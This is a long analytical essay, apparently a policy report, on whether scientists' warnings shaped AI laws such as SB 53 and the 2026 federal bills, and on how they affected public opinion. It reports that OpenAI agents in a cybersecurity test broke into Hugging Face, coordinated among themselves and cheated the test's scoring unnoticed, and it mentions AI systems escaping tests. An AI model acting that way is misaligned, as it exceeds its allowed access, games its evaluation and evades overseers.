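The failure of the 2024 bill and the success of SB 53 in 2025 do not show that respected academics are more effective than campaigners, because much else changed along with the advisers. SB 53 imposed much lighter duties. Anthropic told legislators that it and many other developers already followed the practices the bill required, so companies had less reason to oppose it. AI models had also improved, and by the spring of 2025 developers were reporting that their systems might soon help novices make biological weapons. The federal government had also left room for state laws. Biden's executive order had been revoked, and that summer Blackburn led a successful fight to remove from a federal bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years.

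Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 make it hard to argue that evidence changed his mind. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models. His advisers agreed that small firms could build dangerous models, but he then signed SB 53, whose main duties apply only to firms with revenue above $500 million. If SB 1047's coverage had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53's lighter burden on developers better explains the two decisions. The working group may still have mattered by giving him a respectable reason to sign a bill from the same senator on the same subject.

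The nonprofits' claim to influence is instead that their defeat led to the law. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and Newsom would have had less reason to appoint the group. He wrote in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about possible threats from AI. The sponsors made a similar claim that day in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), but Newsom's words are better evidence because he had just rejected their bill. The nonprofits probably influenced the agenda. The case that they influenced the legal text is weaker, because Wiener had started on the subject before SB 1047 and had two other sponsors to help him.

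Correspondence between Wiener's office and the governor's in August and September 2025 would help show why the audits were dropped. If Newsom's staff asked for their removal, the governor overruled his own advisers on the point they had named their approach after. If Wiener dropped the audits to win votes in the Assembly, he gave up the working group's advice in ordinary legislative bargaining.

The idea of compulsory audits came back in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors. In September, California set rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI supported the California measure, so legislators had reasons to act that they had lacked a year earlier.

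### The federal bills of 2026

The nonprofits' requests to Congress are also on record. On September 16, 2026, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and many other organisations sent a joint letter to the leaders of the US Senate. Their main requests in the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), were that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluators be required to examine advanced models, and that a federal law set a minimum that states may exceed.

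The letter's signers said that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the newest models could do. They had an interest in saying so, but their claim suggests that disclosure was still inadequate a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

At the time of the September letter, the leading proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. The bill already provided for independent reviews. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both provisions predate the letter, so it cannot have caused them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the bill would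 have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

By early December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Request in the September letter | Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Draft SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) |
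|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | No | Developers need approval before release | Yes |
| Independent evaluation | By independent organisations | By independent organisations | By government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws remain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other resources go into them. The centre could require people to keep a certain level of control over the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

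The nonprofits got much of what they wanted in these texts, which Dür would call preference attainment. The change on state laws is the most interesting because it came after the letter, but Obernolte's name had also disappeared from the FRONTIER Act by then and the Democrats had won the midterm elections. Either of those events could explain the change. The letter's signers included consumer and good-government groups such as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, which were also asking Congress to protect state laws. Nobody could tell the scientists' contribution from theirs by reading the letter.

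Events had been pushing Congress in the same direction. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) attributes a wave of statements by lawmakers that September to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned that people could lose control of AI. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same week, after the Hugging Face breach. The pacing provision resembles a request company employees made in "Pacing the Frontier" in July. These people were also scientists or engineers, but legislators may have listened to them because they worked for the developers.

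A nonprofit's draft would be stronger evidence than the letter if it was dated before one of the bills and contained wording that later appeared in that bill. A congressional office's account of why Trahan gave up on replacing the state laws would also be stronger evidence.

It is also unclear whether any of the bills will pass. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His administration prefers voluntary commitments and has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

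## Do scientists' public warnings change what people think?

Legislators respond to voters as well as lobbyists, so scientists who want AI laws also try to warn the public. A warning may make people aware of a danger or worried about it. It may also win their support for a particular policy or make them willing to act, for example by changing their vote, giving money or giving up a product.

Public use of AI can rise even as opinion of it worsens. Between 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 per cent, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

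### What the warnings asked for

The best-known warning is the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets it every year after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 it moved the hands forward by four seconds, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). The new setting is the closest to midnight so far, and the board explains it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). It reflects nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI together, so nobody can tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI.

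The board's longer explanation, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), deals mostly with the use of AI by governments and propagandists. The board worries that officers will rely too heavily on opaque software when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and that faked videos will make it harder for societies to deal with any other threat. The explanation does not discuss people losing control of very capable systems, the main concern of several AI nonprofits.

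The board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, and asked all countries to cooperate against AI-designed biological threats. The board itself said that the major powers had ignored its previous year's warning and become more aggressive. Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI in November 2026 is close to what the board wanted. But Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement in 2024, so neither government needed the clock to learn of the idea.

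In its May 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety asked for much less, saying only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

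The organisers kept the text short because, they said in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

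Five months after the statement, Britain held its AI Safety Summit, where governments commissioned the first international assessment of AI risk. The statement probably made it easier for ministers to talk about extinction, though ChatGPT had already put AI on their agenda. It can't have created the public's worry, because the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future.

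Signers of the Future of Life Institute's October 22, 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000.

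The institute sought signers from well outside science. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The list includes none of the three chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement. A prohibition would have stopped work their companies were funding, whereas the 2023 statement called the risk of extinction a priority without requiring them to do anything.

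In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because someone who does not choose the status quo may want modest rules or have no firm opinion.

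No leading developer gave up the goal of building superintelligence. By November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone caught developing it, and a Democratic congresswoman had called for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The 2025 statement may have made such a ban sound less strange, but by late 2026 politicians had also seen months of news about AI systems escaping from tests.

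### Report cards, resignations and a letter about containment

The Future of Life Institute also rates AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and sharing information. They used public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or were split between a B and a D.

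Anthropic got the highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for "existential safety" was a D+, according to a two-page summary by the Future of Life Institute.

The Index recommends specific changes to companies' practices, such as having OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies answered the questionnaire for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Public grading may have encouraged them, since failing to respond looks bad on a scorecard, but California had also just passed a law that required disclosure. The grades did not stop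 companies from retreating from more demanding promises. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The next warnings came from people who had built the systems. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Other researchers supported the warning, including Paul Christiano, an early AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s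 human extinction warning*.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, followed with video interviews of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least one in ten. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

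These estimates do not show what laboratory staff in general believe. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the speakers through its own contacts and had released only 12 of its 22 interviews. Palisade acknowledged that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The speakers also had no common demand, and Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* criticizes them for leaving viewers without a shared solution, though it says they describe the danger well.

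The open letter of October 13, 2026 was much more practical. About 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. They wanted developers to start by keeping such models on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. They said voluntary commitments were not enough. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

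The letter was less alarmist than its famous signers might suggest. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the scientists as blaming some recent break-ins on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who did not sign, also attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to CNA. He and the signers agree about part of the cause, although they disagree about the risk of human extinction.

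The discussion was already under way when the letter appeared, and two official statements that resemble responses to it came first. About two weeks before the letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international board with a system for reporting incidents. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on the Friday before the letter that the EU's AI Act already dealt with the risk. The UN Secretary-General called in November for countries to share lessons from serious incidents, but the US and Chinese governments had announced their own incident channel in September.

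### Does it help to tell people that scientists agree?

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other news, because researchers show the message to a random group of people and compare them with the rest. Most experiments on scientific agreement have been about climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues proposed that learning that scientists agree leads people to find the problem more believable, worry about it more and finally support action.

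In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message substantially corrected people's estimates of how far scientists agree, with an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. It increased belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the question. Its effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

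A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, so these effects are easier to understand by comparing the average reader of the message with 100 people who have not read it. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average reader gives a higher estimate of scientific agreement than 68 of those people, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. An effect of 0.05 means that the average reader is more worried than only 52 of them. The message therefore raised people's estimates of scientific agreement but changed their feelings about the climate very little.

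A single short message about climate change has small effects, partly because most people have heard about the subject for decades. Večkalov and colleagues found that the message worked better on people who were less familiar with it. This is some reason to expect larger effects from messages about AI, since the public has heard fewer arguments about it.

A bigger difficulty is that AI scientists agree far less. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, taken in December 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent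 loss of human power was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent. The 1,489 answers came from about a tenth of the people contacted, and those who worry about the question may have been more willing to reply.

An honest message could therefore say that most surveyed experts want researchers to take catastrophe seriously, but not that scientists expect one. That message might even calm some people. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked experts and registered American voters about 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. The voters considered the risks more likely and more harmful than the experts did. With climate change, people often underestimate how far scientists agree, so learning the extent of the agreement gives them a reason to worry more, but a voter who already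 worries more than the average AI expert has no such reason.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings say they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

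This is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It does not settle the question for legislators, who have limited time and may pass one bill instead of another. The experiments compared stories about AI, not the people telling them, so they cannot show how much a Nobel laureate's signature adds. They also cannot show whether the concern lasted, because participants answered during an online survey.

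*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) examined something closer to a real warning, but with a much weaker design. It surveyed people at a science book talk at Harvard on March 11, asking them before and after the talk how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they felt and how high a priority it should be. It also compared people who knew the subject well with those who did not.

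Everyone in the survey had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and no comparison group answered the same questions without hearing the talk. When asked the second time, some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. A change during the evening would show that a long discussion can affect an interested audience, but would reveal little about someone who sees the 2023 statement in a headline. In a stronger test, researchers would show randomly chosen people the same warning with and without scientists' names, and question them again a month later.

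### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the public a real incident to think about. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test. The agents that joined the attack did so mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about it at first.

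A before-and-after comparison of opinion needs the same question on both sides of July, and the published polls mostly asked different ones.

| Poll | Before or after the break-in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Before | 80% at least somewhat concerned about AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2026 | After | 36% say AI has a negative effect on society |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | After | 39% say AI has a negative effect on society, 11% a positive one |
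| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | After | 57% say AI is bad for society, 42% good |

Most of the 18-point difference between the last two rows could come from people who had no firm opinion and had to choose one, rather than from people changing their minds in a month. Half of the people in the September poll were unsure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the October poll picked a side.

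The rise from August to September is also weak evidence. Both surveys followed the break-in, so the rise would reflect later news, such as Coxon's resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but that does not show whether opinion changed in July.

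Opinion had been turning against AI long before then. In Pew Research Center surveys reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. Jobs were the main fear. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm had also risen by 11 points in the year before March 2026. Neither the break-in nor the warnings that followed it can explain those changes.

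The October poll gives a hint that the July event affected public opinion. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 per cent of Americans rated hacking of secure computers a "high risk", compared with 65 per cent for job losses and 33 per cent for human extinction. Hacking, which had just been in the news, ranked highest of the listed dangers, while extinction, which scientists had been warning of since 2023, ranked lowest. An earlier poll with the same questions would show whether the July event caused this order or whether Americans already feared hacking most.

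Even good polls could not easily separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because each made the other more newsworthy. Coxon's resignation got more attention because it came soon after the attack, and the scientists who wrote in October used the attack as their main example. The warnings may have influenced the public mostly by offering a way to explain the attack. People could see it as an ordinary security failure, as LeCun largely does, or as an early case of AI systems escaping control.

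Researchers had a better chance to study such an event in 1946, when a Cornell University project arranged national surveys in June and August, before and after the US Navy's widely publicised atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. Cottrell and Eberhart (1948) report in *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* that nearly everyone had heard of the bomb, but far fewer people said they were very worried about it, and that the tests changed attitudes little. The atomic scientists were campaigning hard that summer, so the surveys suggest that neither a public campaign nor a dramatic event was enough to make most Americans anxious. However, Bikini was a weaker test than Hugging Face of whether an event can change attitudes, because everyone already knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

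### From worry to action

By September 2026, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, and 73 per cent were concerned that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Support for policy was also strong, though it depended on the question. Fifty-five per cent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing, 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure. When the pollsters mentioned a possible downside, 73 per cent still thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. Respondents did not have to give anything up, and they may have had many different policies in mind. Probably few had an opinion about containment standards or independent evaluators before the interview.

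The warnings did not cause all of this support. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, before the break-in and the autumn's resignations, three quarters of Americans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Scientists who campaign for regulation are therefore mostly addressing people who already agree, and the harder task is to make those people care enough to base their vote on it.

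There is much less evidence that people are willing to act. The superintelligence statement took a few minutes to sign and attracted over 50,000 signatures worldwide. By comparison, 1 per cent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people. Most people were never asked to sign, so the total does not show that they refused, but it is fairly small given that 64 per cent of poll respondents shared the statement's view.

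Americans have put more visible pressure on politicians over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, than over the risk of extinction from AI. About two thirds oppose new data centres, and even more oppose them in their own community. Neighbours complain of noise, and they know which building they want stopped and which local officials can stop it, while people worried about extinction have no such official to call.

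### Does fear fade without a remedy?

Some of the Americans interviewed in 1946 said they didn't worry about the bomb because they couldn't change anything, or because they left it to the government. The communication scholar Kim Witte (1992) developed a theory around this reaction in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. Witte argued that people who see a threat also judge whether they can do anything effective about it. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

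On this view, the Palisade interviews could do more harm than good. A viewer who hears that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and then hears twelve people disagree about what to do, may stop watching. The October letter should work better because it names measures that an engineer can carry out, such as disconnecting a test computer from the internet.

Studies of frightening messages support only part of this theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups of participants, totalling more than 27,000 people. Messages that told people how to protect themselves had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.21 for messages without such advice. In the imaginary queue, a message with advice would move the average person from ahead of 50 people to ahead of about 67, and one without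 advice would move them to ahead of about 58. Advice therefore roughly doubled the effect, but frightening people without it did not generally backfire.

These studies are mostly about health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. The remedies for a loss of control over AI depend on governments and a few companies, so members of the public can only press them to act. Adding a remedy to a warning about AI could therefore help less than it does in the health studies, unless campaigners also give people something to do, such as asking a senator to support a particular bill.

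Polls show that concern about AI has grown for five years, although governments have done little to relieve it. This is further evidence that fear doesn't simply fade. But the concern may have lasted because people kept getting new reasons to worry, first about jobs and then about hacking. Pollsters also interview different people each time, so average concern could rise even if many individuals became frightened and then lost interest.

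Another reason for campaigners to leave out a remedy is that it divides the people they want to sign. In 2023 the heads of three rival companies could sign a statement about extinction risk because it did not commit them to anything. The organisers wanted to make the subject respectable, and famous names from industry helped more than a plan would have. By October 2026 the subject was well known, and scientists who gave only general warnings would have been repeating what most Americans already believed.

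## Do scientists lose credibility when they campaign or disagree in public?

A scientist who asks for containment standards or tells people to write to a senator has taken a side, and opponents can then treat the scientist as one more campaigner. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, scientists need public trust to warn people of dangers and to keep public money for research. On this view, every campaign uses up some of that trust.

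The opposing view is that staying silent also does harm. A commentary from Massey University argues that scientists who think advocacy is incompatible with objectivity leave public debate to interest groups, whose positions may not be based on evidence. In AI, those groups include companies with their own lobbyists, so senators will still hear about AI even if independent researchers stay silent.

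Both views can be right. The practical question is how much trust a scientist loses by campaigning, and researchers have measured this.

### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. Different versions of the post represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that, among the 1,235 participants, Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. It fell only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

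With about 200 people for each version, the experiment would usually have missed a loss of credibility smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. It also tested a mild form of campaigning, one post by a stranger, Wilson, without the replies from opponents that a scientist who campaigns for years attracts. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the findings, warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

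The journal *Nature* did much more damage when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, compared about 2,000 people who read about the endorsement with about 2,000 who did not. The first group saw a summary, the headline and the opening paragraph, according to the partisan blog Legal Insurrection. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on Covid-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them. Their trust in scientists generally also fell, though Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in a reproduction study, describe this drop as considerably smaller. The effects on Biden supporters were positive, small and mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

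*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that most people in most countries trust scientists, with an average score of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents also wanted scientists to take an active part in society and policymaking, as members of the team wrote in Social Science Space's *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (2025). This is some evidence against a general rule that scientists should stay silent, although respondents may have imagined scientists who agree with them. Cologna and colleagues add that distrust among even a small minority may affect how policymakers use evidence. Distrust can certainly have this effect when the minority holds the presidency or a committee chair.

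In American surveys published in 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the public viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. People worried mainly that AI scientists' work would have unintended consequences. Researchers who warn about such consequences share this concern, which probably makes their warnings easier to believe. Opinion of AI scientists was also less divided by party than opinion of climate scientists, an advantage that AI scientists could lose.

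### Why an endorsement costs more than a policy view

The simplest explanation is that scientists can support a policy while staying close to what they know. A climate scientist who wants lower emissions from coal plants is drawing on climate science. Someone who endorses a presidential candidate also takes on the candidate's views about taxes, abortion and immigration, subjects on which an editor of *Nature* has no special knowledge. Half the electorate also learns that the endorser wants their side to lose.

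Readers' expectations probably matter too. Readers already assume that a climate scientist wants emissions cut, so they learn little about Wilson when he says so, but they expect a scientific journal to stay out of elections. Wilson's post about nuclear power fits both explanations, because whether to build reactors depends on cost, waste and accident risk as well as the climate, and some people who want climate action oppose nuclear power.

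The two experiments differed in other ways, so neither explanation is certain. Kotcher's team tested a fictional man, Wilson, while Zhang tested a famous institution. The main result for Wilson was an average over all participants, whereas Zhang separated the supporters of the two candidates. An average can hide a loss of trust among conservatives if liberals' trust rises. To settle this, researchers would have to show the same AI scientist stating a policy view in one version and endorsing a candidate in another, and report the results by party.

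Until somebody does that, it seems reasonable for AI researchers to argue for particular bills and avoid endorsing politicians. Bodies that want both parties to trust them also have reason to find supporters in both, as the Future of Life Institute did for its 2025 statement on superintelligence. This may get harder as AI bills acquire sponsors from only one party.

### Nuclear winter

The dispute over nuclear winter went on for years, whereas experiments last a few minutes. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate after a nuclear war. In many of their scenarios with several thousand megatons, smoke and dust spread around the northern hemisphere within two weeks and cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal. Temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons used against cities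 could have a severe effect.

Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, announced the result in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on October 30, 1983. A public relations firm helped with a conference that began in Washington the next day. The paper appeared in *Science* on December 23. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan argued that there might be a threshold of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads above which a war would cause the catastrophe, and that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it.

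Critics objected that the public had heard the conclusion almost two months before other scientists could read the published paper. The team could answer that it had presented the work to a closed meeting of scientists that April. But outsiders could not check what had happened there, and Sagan was already using the result to recommend a policy.

Criticism of the model was fairer. The model was one-dimensional, so it calculated how temperature changed with height but left out geography, winds, seasons and the heat that oceans supply to land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model that included these. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 they reported much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter, and rejected the idea of a sharp threshold. They still thought the effects on climate could be serious, in part because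 crops can fail without a freeze. The same year Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Nature* that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity.

The original five published a revision in *Science* in 1990, using three-dimensional simulations. They now expected summer temperatures on land at northern mid-latitudes to fall by an average of 10 to 20°C, with larger drops in some places. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that the cooling after a large war could last for years, longer than anyone had calculated in the 1980s. Researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. The basic mechanism has held up better than the first numbers, and much better than the threshold on which Sagan based his recommendation.

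The nuclear winter warning's effect on policy is doubtful. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible, but treated this as support for the Reagan administration's existing policies, including missile defence, which Sagan opposed. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He had made the decisions himself, but he said this more than a decade later, and the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons. Both sides seem to have used the warning in their arguments without it clearly settling any of them.

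The scientists' standing did not collapse either. In 1985 the American Physical Society gave the five its Leo Szilard Award, for physics in the public interest. Sagan's reputation suffered more than his co-authors' did. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough to do so, and he later admitted the mistake in print. The National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him in 1992, but nuclear winter may not have been the reason, since many members also disliked his popular science work.

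Among experts, the campaign hurt the scientists' credibility most where it went beyond their calculations. The team could defend the claim that smoke would cool the land, and later models supported it. Sagan had much less support for his estimate of how many warheads governments could safely keep, and critics used this weakness against the team's other claims.

### How far AI researchers disagree

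Turco's team could at least improve its model and run it again. AI researchers have no accepted model of how a loss of control would happen, so people mostly rely on surveys to learn what these researchers think.

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey series since 2016. For its latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people, or 10 per cent, replied, and that the team analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

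*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the main question from the 2023 round, in which AI Impacts asked respondents how likely they thought future AI progress was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. The question also covers futures in which people survive without power over their affairs. Campaigners sometimes omit that part, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when he told TVW that the median researcher saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all".

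The spread of estimates is more informative than the median. A quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Because 72 per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything. But respondents split almost evenly over which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

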